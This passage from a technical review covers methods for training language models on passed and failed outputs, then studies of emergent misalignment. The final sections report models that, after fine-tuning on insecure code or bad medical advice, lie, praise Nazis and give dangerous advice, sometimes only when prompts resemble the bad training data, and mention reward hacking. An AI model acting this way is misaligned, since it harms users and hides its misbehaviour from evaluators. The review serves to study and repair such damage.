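For failures, this amounts to subtracting the SFT loss, and the result has no minimum. With r at −0.2, cutting a failed answer's probability from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 0.46. Cutting it to 0.01% lowers the loss by another 0.46, as does every further tenfold cut. Training can keep lowering the loss by making an already negligible answer even less likely, while degrading everything else the model has learned. DPO avoids this because its loss flattens towards zero.

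Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, keep the logarithm for passes and replace it with the plain probability for failures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RIFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{passes}}\left[r\,\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{failures}}\left[r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

A failure with r at −0.2 now contributes between 0 and 0.2, so making it ever less likely can reduce the loss only by a limited amount. The push also weakens as the answer becomes less likely. If the formula is taken literally and applied to the probability of the whole answer, the push weakens far too soon. A 300-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, so its term would have no practical effect. The paper's appendix discusses the penalty token by token, which makes more sense and is the better choice for reimplementing the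 method.

The experiments sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems or 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a larger collection. Answers that passed received a reward of 1, and those that failed received −0.2. The table gives average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks.

| Model | Training problems | Start | RFT | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
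| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

RIFT does best in every comparison, but training on failures may not explain all of its advantage. RFT ran at five times RIFT's learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights. On a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, RFT lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9% while RIFT raised it to 44.0%, as one might expect if RFT's updates were too large. Running RIFT with the failures' reward set to zero would isolate their effect. Liu and colleagues instead varied that reward from −0.2 to −0.8, which changed the average by less than a point.

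RIFT also scored higher than DPO, but that DPO run paired each sampled answer with the dataset's reference solution, rather than pairing one of the model's passing outputs with a failing one. The comparison therefore has little bearing on verified pairs.

The practical case for RIFT is stronger. Qwen3-1.7B produced both right and wrong answers on only 32% of the MATH problems, so pairing would have left out the other 68%. RIFT also needed about 20 gigabytes of memory for training, compared with 43 for DPO, because it has no reference model. (Computing DPO's reference probabilities once, before training, would remove much of that difference.) RIFT is therefore worth trying when pairs are scarce or memory is short, using RFT trained at the same learning rate as the baseline.

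### Training on failures alone

Some checks are reliable only when they reject an output. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes two simple tests may still be wrong. On three coding benchmarks, between 21% and 65% of Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests failed the full test suite. Every loss described so far would make the model more likely to write such programs.

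Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, train only on the rejected answers. Their method, NOPO, is a form of online reinforcement learning. It samples G answers to a prompt, of which c pass, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NOPO}} = \frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\ \text{rejected}} \frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

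The logarithm keeps the loss above zero. With β at 0.1, the loss pushes a rejected answer's probability down about half as strongly as it did at first once the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and a tenth as strongly once it has fallen by 30.

The factor c/G addresses the problem that failures show the model what to avoid but not what to do instead. If every answer to a prompt fails, c is zero and the prompt has no effect. If some pass, lowering the probability of the failures is more likely to raise the probability of an acceptable answer. The passing answers are used only to calculate c, and the model isn't trained to imitate them. Removing this factor lowered the average on three unseen coding benchmarks from 41.4% to 38.5%.

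The table shows pass@k for Qwen3-4B on CodeContests. Training used the public tests, about two per problem, and scoring used the full suite. GRPO treated every pass as a success.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

These models were trained and tested on the same problems, though without access to the hidden tests. On three other coding benchmarks, average pass@16 rose from 23.7% to 29.5% with NOPO and fell slightly with GRPO, so NOPO's gain carries over to new problems.

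But NOPO barely improves accuracy on a single attempt. Despite its faulty rewards, GRPO scored ten points higher at pass@1 on CodeContests, so it was the better choice for a system that has to answer once. A high pass@16 is useful only if something can pick out the right answer, and NOPO is meant for cases where no complete check exists. It therefore suits a team that will later apply a slower or more expensive check, such as human review, to several candidates.

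NOPO also needs a check that catches most failures. On olympiad maths, where the model judged its own solutions, it flagged only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, and NOPO's results were within a point of GRPO's. Xu and colleagues warn that long training on failures can make the model's outputs increasingly random. They monitored for this and kept the last checkpoint from before it happened, which is a sensible precaution for anyone using the method.

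### Imitating failures

A failed solution may contain a lot of sound reasoning. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training models on such solutions with ordinary SFT. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to maths problems, and trained five other models on either the solutions with right answers or the ones with wrong answers.

The models trained on failures scored on average only 0.6 points lower on maths than those trained on successes, and they scored 12 points higher on general reasoning tests outside maths. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 44.5% on the general reasoning tests before training, 51.4% after training on successes and 66.2% after training on failures. Training on both gave 65.6%, with almost no loss on maths.

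Tian and colleagues suggest that failures are more varied, which keeps the model from settling into a few templates. This may not be the full explanation. When another model sorted the 3,660 failed maths solutions by type of error, it put 71% in a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests that the grading was often at fault and many of these "failures" may have been correct. The general tests also seem sensitive to answer format. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but 0.5% on a harder version, far below chance. Some of the 12 points may come from learning to answer in a form the scorer can read.

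The failures also came from a different model, so the result may not apply to self-training. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on its own failing programs, its pass@1 did not change. Training on failures is therefore hard to recommend as a way to improve a model at the task being checked. The result with another model's failures is a better reason to test outside the training domain, where a strict filter may hurt performance in ways that in-domain scores don't measure.

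### Training on corrected failures

A correction gives the model a target. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the model first answers a question, and a script checks the result. If a solution to the clips problem ends in 144, the model is told that the answer is wrong and asked to start again. If the second attempt reaches the correct answer, 72, the whole transcript becomes a training example. Unlike STaR's hints, the retry prompt never includes the right answer. When the first attempt is correct, the model is asked to rephrase it, which usually produces a shorter solution.

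SFT on 6,000 of these transcripts teaches the model both to revise an answer and to write the full sequence of attempt, verdict and revision unprompted. On a set of competition problems, a second attempt raised the original Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 points after this training. The drawback is that the trained model writes very long answers, because it has learned to make an attempt and then redo it.

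A second phase is more direct. The model writes an answer, and a frozen copy of the model receives that answer together with the verdict. At each token, the copy computes probabilities for the next token given the verdict, and the model trains to match them. If the copy then assigns a low probability to the doubling in "48 × 2", the model receives a correction at that step. This has a similar purpose to cutting a failed solution at its fatal step, but it doesn't require sampling dozens of continuations.

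| Average of eight maths and code tests | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| RFT | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| First phase only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| Both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

He and colleagues gave all the methods the same questions and equalized their compute. Longer answers might explain some of the first phase's lead, but not the final result, because the second phase halved the length and left the Qwen model's answers shorter than any baseline's. The method takes more work to set up than DPO, and it depends on the model being able to fix an answer known to contain a mistake. When the model can do that, the method clearly beats RFT, by 6.0 points on the Qwen model and 4.8 on the Olmo model.

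### Offline passes or online reinforcement learning

All the pair-based methods above train on a fixed set of samples, which gradually stops matching what the model would now generate, whereas online reinforcement learning has to run generation and training together. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*. They ran six rounds of DPO on 8,000 MATH problems, with right answers as positives and wrong ones as negatives, and compared the results with those of published models trained online on the same problems.

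| Training | Average of 5 tests | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 64.8 | 25.6 | 37.5 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 74.8 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 4 A800s, under 1 day |
| PURE-VR (online) | 47.7 | 79.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 8 A100s, 1 day |
| SimpleRL-Zero (online) | 46.9 | 78.0 | 36.6 | 60.0 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days |

Iterative DPO did save computation, using under 4 processor-days compared with 8 and 48 for the other methods. The claim that it performed equally well has weaker support. Its average depends largely on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems, so its lead there amounts to three questions. PURE-VR did better on all three of the larger tests, by 1.5 to 5 points. A fairer summary is that DPO achieved most of the gain in half the processor time or less.

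How much DPO helps also depends on the starting model. One round with pairs chosen by the final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B from 56.7% to 63.0% on four maths tests, but Llama-3.1-8B only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu and colleagues found that performance nearly levelled off after three rounds, and then sampled at higher temperatures to get more varied answers. They conclude that DPO explores too little to sustain improvement over long training, and suggest efficient online methods as one way to improve further.

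Online training does not always beat offline training on a small budget. In the *Self-Distillation Zero* experiments, GRPO did slightly worse than plain RFT on both models. A team that has only one machine or wants to inspect its data before training loses little by starting offline. Online training makes more sense once offline rounds have stopped helping and the check is reliable enough to withstand long optimization.

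Guo and colleagues chose DPO over GRPO for another reason. After several rounds of SFT, their model seldom failed, and GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from a group in which every answer passes. With offline training, one can search a large pool of samples once, keep the informative pairs (10,000 in their case) and train only on those. But the whole pool must still be generated, which often takes longer than training. In the iterative DPO runs, each round took 2 to 2.5 hours of sampling and one hour of training. Guo and colleagues' ablation has no GRPO run, so we don't know how much time they saved.

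## Repairing errors learned from noisy demonstrations

By the time a team has built a good check, its model may already have been trained with SFT on flawed data. Human solutions contain mistakes, and solutions written by a weaker model contain more. SFT teaches the model these mistakes along with everything else. Further training on the model's own verified answers might correct them with little effort, without going back to the original data.

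### When a verified pass could work

After SFT on flawed data, a model can usually still produce some correct answers. Suppose a model has learned from bad demonstrations to double Natalia's April sales instead of halving them, and now reaches the correct answer, 72, only 20% of the time. Eight samples will include at least one correct solution 83% of the time, and the samples that double the sales provide negatives containing the mistake the data taught.

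If the model never samples a correct answer, training has no correct answer to reinforce. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Sudoku with online reinforcement learning, giving 0.1 points for the right format and 0.9 for the right solution. The model initially solved none of the test puzzles, and its reward stayed at 0.1. This model lacked the skill from the start, but training on verified outputs would fail in the same way if bad data had removed the skill.

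A pass also fails if the check contains the same errors as the demonstrations, for example because both came from one faulty answer key. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on wrong reference answers did 8% to 10% worse in maths than models trained on correct ones. For database queries, real annotators' mistakes lowered performance by 5% to 12%. They also found correct answers in the supposedly all-wrong training data for which earlier studies had reported almost no loss. The breakdown point doesn't cover this danger, because it applies only when the check's mistakes are unrelated to what the model has learned.

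### Small models as flawed supervisors

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*. They wanted realistic mistakes on tasks with known answers, so they used small models as supervisors. They trained one small model on half of the correct data and had it write demonstrations for the other half. They trained a second model of the same size to pick the better of two answers. They then trained a larger model on the flawed demonstrations with SFT, followed by several rounds of DPO on its own answers, ranked by the second model.

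Smaller models supervised larger ones in four settings. On GSM8K, a model with 2 billion parameters (2B) supervised a 7B model, and a 7B model supervised a 70B one. A 2B model supervised a 70B model in writing SQL database queries. A 2B model also supervised a 7B model in following ordinary instructions while refusing unsafe ones.

After SFT, the larger model outperformed its supervisor in every setting, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalization*. The larger model still fell far short of the same model trained on correct demonstrations, and DPO with the small judge's rankings did little or nothing to narrow that gap. The table shows GSM8K accuracy for the 7B model supervised by the 2B model.

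| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, own answers compared with the demonstrations | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| cDPO, which allows for misordered pairs | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO, which also allows for them | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement (explained below) | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

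Each score has a standard error of about a point, so the differences between the DPO variants mean little, but label refinement's lead in the last two rounds is clear. Ye and colleagues even helped DPO by training it only on the 15% of comparisons about which the judge was most confident. With all the comparisons, its accuracy after one round was 32% instead of 36%.

They then replaced the small judge with an exact evaluator that compared answers with the key. With this change, DPO did improve the model trained on flawed demonstrations, which is the closest thing to a direct confirmation that a verified pass can work. The paper shows the gains only in a chart, whose scale ends at about 10% of the starting accuracy. The model started out solving a little over a third of the problems, so this partial repair added at most three or four percentage points.

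A better loss might have repaired more errors. None of these runs included a supervised loss term on the positive outputs, and in Pang and colleagues' experiments, DPO alone achieved only about a third of the gain of DPO combined with such a term. Ye and colleagues also did not try RFT, the simplest way to train on verified outputs.

### Why unreliable feedback prevents large repairs

Ye and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to β, which controls how much the factor exp(r/β) can change the starting probability of an answer with reward r.

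Suppose a damaged model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one tempting mistake 10% of the time, and other wrong answers 60% of the time. An exact check gives the right answer a reward of 1 and everything else 0. A flawed check does the same, except that it gives the tempting mistake 1.2. The table shows how often the best model under each check would be right.

| β | Exact check | Flawed check |
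|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 54% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 58% |
| 0.1 | over 99% | 29% |

With an exact check, a smaller β is always better. With the flawed check, accuracy never gets above about 59%, and at β = 0.1 the model ends up worse than it began because it now makes the tempting mistake 71% of the time. This is *overoptimization*, in which training keeps improving the score after the answers have stopped improving. A large β prevents it but also prevents most of the repair. That is acceptable for a model that is already mostly right, but not for a badly damaged one, which needs a large change.

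The GSM8K experiments showed the same pattern. Ye and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 10 and compared exact rankings, the small judge's rankings and an even mixture of the two. With exact rankings, smaller values of β worked better, and the runs that moved furthest from the starting model gained the most. With the small judge, only a narrow range of fairly large values helped. A β of 0.1, which Pang and colleagues used with an answer key, is therefore a risky default for a repair that relies on a judging model.

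Robust losses such as cDPO and rDPO are meant for pairs misordered at random. A small model's mistakes are systematic, which probably explains why these losses did not help here. They did better in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, which trained a model on images and text. Plain DPO on pairs ordered by a verifier scored 50.5%, below the untrained model, while rDPO scored 52.0%, above it. Choosing the pairs more carefully raised DPO's score to 54.0%. Correcting the order of those pairs with the true answers added only 0.8 points, so most of the gain came from leaving out bad pairs.

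### Replacing the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues propose using the comparisons to repair the data instead of the model. Each round of *iterative label refinement* has these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it has not seen, since on familiar prompts it would tend to repeat the mistakes it had memorized.
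3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the data per round and starting with the most confident verdicts.
5. Retrain the original model on the whole updated set, from its state before any SFT.

Retraining from scratch lets the model change a lot without keeping the previous version's errors. The judge's mistakes also do less harm, because each one can add at most one bad answer to the data.

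The judge doesn't have to be very good. Let a be the share of prompts where the demonstration is right and the new answer wrong, b the share where it is the other way round, and c the chance that the judge picks the right one. The correct share of the data then changes by

$$bc - a(1-c)$$

which is positive whenever c is greater than a/(a + b). If demonstrations are right 25% of the time and new answers 35% of the time, with independent errors, any judge that is right more than 38% of the time improves the data. Once the two are equally accurate, the judge has to beat a coin toss.

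When Ye and colleagues accepted new answers without any judge, performance fell in all four settings. By the same arithmetic, this should have helped as long as the new answers were better on average. They suggest model collapse as the reason. Unselected model answers may lose something, such as variety, that a count of correct answers does not measure.

Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, though it gained only a few points on GSM8K with the 7B model. It did much better with exact comparisons, and the repaired demonstrations approached or passed the accuracy of the model trained on correct data.

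A study with human workers gave a similar result. The workers wrote 1,000 answers to general instructions, with one to two minutes for each answer and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain "random forest", a machine learning method, described a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced that answer with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with a 70B model, refinement improved results quickly and consistently. DPO improved slowly with a large β, and with a small β it improved at first and then levelled off. GPT-4o scored the answers, and models used as judges tend to score longer answers higher, so some of the gain could come from replacing the workers' short answers with fuller ones.

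Label refinement is better when the check is unreliable, mistakes are common throughout the demonstrations, and the team still has the original data and the pre-SFT model. Each round takes about as much compute as a full SFT run, and the method ends with one more run on the finished data. Further training on the model's own outputs makes more sense when the check is close to exact, or when the original data are unavailable, as with most open-weight models. A team that has an exact check and the data can instead discard the demonstrations that fail, repeat SFT, and then run DPO, which also improved the model in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

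### Two earlier methods

In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) used DPO without ground-truth answers. A small model wrote solutions for Llama-2-70B, and the first stage kept only those whose final answer matched one the larger model had reached by itself from a few examples. With a 2B supervisor, SFT on these solutions scored 27 points higher on GSM8K than SFT on everything the small model wrote. In the second stage, the larger model used its own confidence to build preference pairs for DPO. Many of them had a small model's mistake as the negative, such as overlooking the word "twice". This stage added another 8.5 points.

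Ye and colleagues also compared the larger model's answers with the small model's demonstrations, in the second row of the GSM8K table, and gained almost nothing. The difference is most likely because their small model also ranked the pairs, whereas here the larger model did. They also filtered the demonstrations first, which left their larger model with fewer errors to unlearn.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) dealt with flawed references in machine translation. SFT on human translations teaches a model to imitate them even where it could do better. The researchers had automatic scorers rate three translations of each sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by the model itself. The human reference often lost. The highest-rated translation became the positive and the lowest-rated the negative, whatever their source. The loss is

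$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\right) + \log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\right]$$

The method is DPO without the frozen reference model, plus a supervised term on the positive. Without the reference model, training no longer keeps the model close to one trained on flawed translations. With about 22,000 sentence pairs, the method brought a 13B model level with GPT-4 on standard translation tests. Some of that gain comes from distillation, since GPT-4 produced many of the positives. The evaluation also partly relied on the same scorers used to choose the pairs.

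### Reinforcement learning after flawed training

Few published experiments directly test training on verified outputs after SFT on noisy demonstrations. Apart from those by Ye and colleagues, the main ones use online reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs.

In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) corrupted GSM8K solutions with a script that inserted typical model errors and carried the wrong number through the later steps. They built 360 corrupted training sets, which differed in the type, place and frequency of the errors, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The share of test problems solved in two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean data to an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. GRPO, which checked the model's answers against the correct ones, then raised the average to about 60% at every level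 of corruption. The model that started from clean data reached 60.7%, and the worst of the others was 1.8 points lower.

The lowest score after SFT was about 0.04%. At that rate, eight samples for each of the 7,473 training problems would contain about 24 correct solutions, too few for an offline round. Online training can learn from each correct solution as soon as the model produces it. This model was probably less damaged than its score suggests, because the lowest scores tended to come from data with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where only the last line needs fixing.

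Much of this may not have been repair. GRPO without SFT reached only 35.0%, and its solutions were badly formatted. SFT on eight three-line sums with wrong totals, followed by GRPO, reached 69.3%, well above the result with clean demonstrations. SFT seems to have taught the model mainly how to lay out an answer, and reinforcement learning then taught it to solve the problems. The training wasn't especially short, at 40,000 steps with eight samples each, but a run took only about three processor-hours because the model was so small.

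Cai and colleagues found similar tolerance on most of their eight kinds of puzzle. Models first trained on wrong solutions followed much the same pattern after reinforcement learning as those first trained on correct ones. But the wrong solutions came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same puzzles, so they may have contained a good deal of useful reasoning.

When the researchers instead shuffled good solutions among the puzzles, so that each prompt was paired with another puzzle's answer, reinforcement learning almost stopped working. On two kinds of puzzle, the reward rose slightly over 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. The model had learned false links between prompts and answers, and further training could not remove them. Demonstrations attached to the wrong prompts are therefore worth removing before SFT, because repairing the model afterwards is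 much harder.

Full recovery is less certain for models that, like most models needing repair, have already learned to follow instructions and lay out their answers. The 1B model had not learned these skills, so even bad demonstrations taught it something useful. The content of earlier training can also affect what reinforcement learning achieves. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on varied correct solutions of its own before reinforcement learning. This raised pass@64 by about 2% to 7% on six maths benchmarks compared with reinforcement learning alone.

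### Repairing preference pairs before training

Preference data can also be noisy, so a team can look for misordered pairs before running DPO. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) did this for HH-RLHF, a public set of 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers ranked by people. A model estimates how likely each recorded preference is, first without an example and then with each of 15 similar pairs as an example, one at a time. A pair is suspect if the examples change the estimate unusually strongly in either direction. Scoring the whole set took under ten hours of processor time.

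A judging model then compared each of about 8,500 suspects with the similar pair that conflicted with it most. It judged the suspect to be at fault 32% of the time, against 15% for randomly chosen pairs. Song and colleagues used these verdicts to make two repaired versions of the data, and made a third version by deleting every suspect regardless of verdict. They then trained a 9B model on each version with DPO. The table shows how often each trained model ranked the better answer higher, both on a corrected test set and on the 142 test pairs whose order had been reversed.

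| Training data | Corrected test set | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 69.0% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 69.6% | 71.8% |
| Misordered pairs flipped, other confirmed errors deleted | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| All suspects deleted, without a judge | 69.7% | 72.5% |

The gains are small. The best result on the reversed pairs is five more correct out of 142, and each row comes from a single run. The benefit is probably real, though, because when Song and colleagues repeated the last fifth of training five times, every model trained on the flipped data beat every model trained on the original data on the reversed pairs. A larger benefit was hardly possible, because the repair left most of the errors in place. If 15% of all pairs are faulty, the set contains about 24,000 bad pairs, and the audit confirmed fewer than 4,000.

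Whether to flip or delete a suspect pair depends on how sure the team is that it is misordered. If a pair is misordered with probability w, flipping it leaves it misordered with probability 1 − w, so flipping helps only when w is above one half. Most of the suspect pairs were in the right order, so flipping them all would have done harm. Deleting them all discarded nearly 5,000 pairs that the judge had cleared, yet it worked almost as well as the more careful repair. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that wrong examples do more harm than missing ones.

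DPO training gives another way to find bad pairs. After one pass over the original data, the model ranked 71% of clean pairs in the recorded order but only 41% of the confirmed errors, even though it had trained on both. A team can log each pair's margin and recheck the pairs that the model still ranks against the recorded order late in training. Some of these will be correct but hard to learn, so they should not be deleted automatically.

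## Repairing harmful behaviour learned from bad data

Training a model on bad examples from one field can make it behave harmfully in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case from 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

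The usual test is to ask the model open-ended questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A judging model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers (coherence above 50) that score below 30 for alignment.

### How much bad data it takes

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples wrong. They conclude that 10% is enough to dramatically reduce both performance and safety. Their tables support only part of that conclusion. The following results are for models trained on finance data with obvious errors and tested on about 100 finance questions and a separate set of unrelated questions.

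| Wrong examples | "Excellent" finance answers | Dangerous finance answers | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 25% | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 17 | 10 | 0% |
| 75% | 6 | 51 | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 72 | 22.5% |

The sharp loss at 10% was a fall in the number of excellent answers, and nearly all the other answers were still "good". Dangerous finance advice appeared at 50%, and emergent misalignment only at 75%. The results for law were similar, but the coding models gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions even at 90%.

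Errors in the training data may not explain the loss of excellent answers, since the model gave about as many with 10% wrong data as with 50%. The comparison model had no fine-tuning, so the drop could come from imitating plainer answers, whether right or wrong. The study did not include a model fine-tuned on 6,000 correct examples, which would have settled this.

Finding no misaligned answers to standard questions is also weak evidence that a model is safe. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. With up to 90% insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared with as little as 5%. They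 call this *conditional misalignment*. Nobody has established a safe share of bad data. Any test for damage should include prompts that resemble the suspect examples.

The test should also report each behaviour separately. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours and finds that a low overall rate can hide a large shift in one of them.

### Correcting harmful examples instead of deleting them

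*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting harmful training examples with replacing their bad answers with correct ones. The training data combined 6,849 examples of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary chats. Epifano took a random portion of the bad examples and either left it unchanged, deleted it, or had a small Gemini model rewrite the answers correctly at similar length. Epifano then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each version of the data for the same number of steps, in three runs. The misalignment rate was 28.5% when the data was left unchanged.

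| Bad examples changed | Rate after deletion | Rate after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting 25% of the bad examples beat deleting them by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 13.2). At 10%, the difference could be due to chance. The small benefit of deleting 25% could also be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from a 5.4-point fall to a 2-point rise. At 25%, correction also led to better medical answers than deletion, by 12.9 points out of 100.

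Training for the same number of steps put deletion at a slight disadvantage. The model saw each remaining example about 1.14 times, so its exposure to bad advice fell by 14% instead of 25%. This does not explain the result. When Epifano replaced the deleted examples with human answers to unrelated Stack Exchange questions, exposure fell by the full 25%, but the misalignment rate was still 26.3%.

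Several further comparisons tried to identify which part of a correction does the work, and most of them were inconclusive:

- Rewording 10% of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice gave 29.6%, which is not clearly different from leaving them alone.
- Correct answers supplied with the dataset gave 25.1%, close to the 24.8% for the rewritten ones, but three runs can't rule out a difference of a few points.
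- Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding correct answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, between deletion and correction. The gap to correction was statistically clear in the first three runs but not in three more.

More surprisingly, having a model rewrite the human answers to the Stack Exchange questions, without any instruction about safety, lowered the rate from 26.3% to 21.8%, although the difference was not clear with one of the three judging models. The askers had accepted the human answers, so correctness alone probably doesn't explain the drop. Text in the style of a helpful assistant may itself pull the model being trained back towards its normal behaviour. Asking the rewriter to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference.

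Correction also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and by 14.9 points on bad financial advice. In a test on *reward hacking* (getting a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task), correction lowered a 100-point hacking score by 21.0 points more than deletion did. Epifano had set a threshold of 21.3 points in advance and therefore counts the result as unresolved.

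### Repairing a model that is already affected

Epifano also took the models trained on the untouched data and trained them for another 107 steps, on 1,712 examples of one kind.

| Further training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to the original medical questions | 2.4% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |

The last two rows suggest that to repair a model whose training data is unavailable, a team needs to know only which field the bad data came from. Ordinary chat probably helped less because the damaged model already predicted it well. The model's loss per token started at 0.63 on chat, compared with 1.49 on the corrections, so training had less to change.

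Quick repairs deserve some suspicion. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely an effect of response length. Epifano matched the chat answers to the corrections in length, so length is unlikely to explain the gap between them. The repair was still incomplete, since the quality of medical answers remained at least 10 points below the original model's. Epifano also did not test for conditional misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues found after training models on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless chats. Those models passed the standard test but still misbehaved on prompts with cues from the code.

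### Using the model's own misaligned answers as negatives

The corrections above came from another model and trained the damaged one by SFT. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, instead used preference pairs that the model made itself, and trained on them while the harmful fine-tuning was still going on. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

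It looks like the combined loss that Pang and colleagues used, but the SFT term here applies to the harmful coding examples, not to the positives. Only the DPO term works against misalignment. (The paper's printed DPO formula lacks its minus sign, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the standard one.)

To make a pair, a frozen copy of the model checks an answer against Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid harming people. If the answer fails, it becomes the negative. The model then answers the same question again, with instructions to follow the laws without refusing or mentioning them, and this answer becomes the positive.

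In five runs with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the alignment score after training averaged 91 out of 100 with the DPO term and 85 without it. With the term, the model learned the coding task equally well, and training took only about 3% longer. Kolář could also start from any checkpoint of a misaligned model and bring its score back up.

The gain is real but small, and an average can be good even when a few answers are terrible. The paper gives no misalignment rate, so its figures cannot be compared with Epifano's. It also doesn't make clear whether the questions used for the pairs differed from the 24 used for testing.

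Kolář reports in a single sentence that SFT without negatives did not work, but gives no numbers and does not describe the runs.

### Why SFT failed there and worked elsewhere

Other studies give strong evidence that SFT can repair a misaligned model. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from 12 combinations of topic and task, such as medical advice or sports summaries. SFT on good answers from almost any single combination then brought the misalignment rate close to zero.

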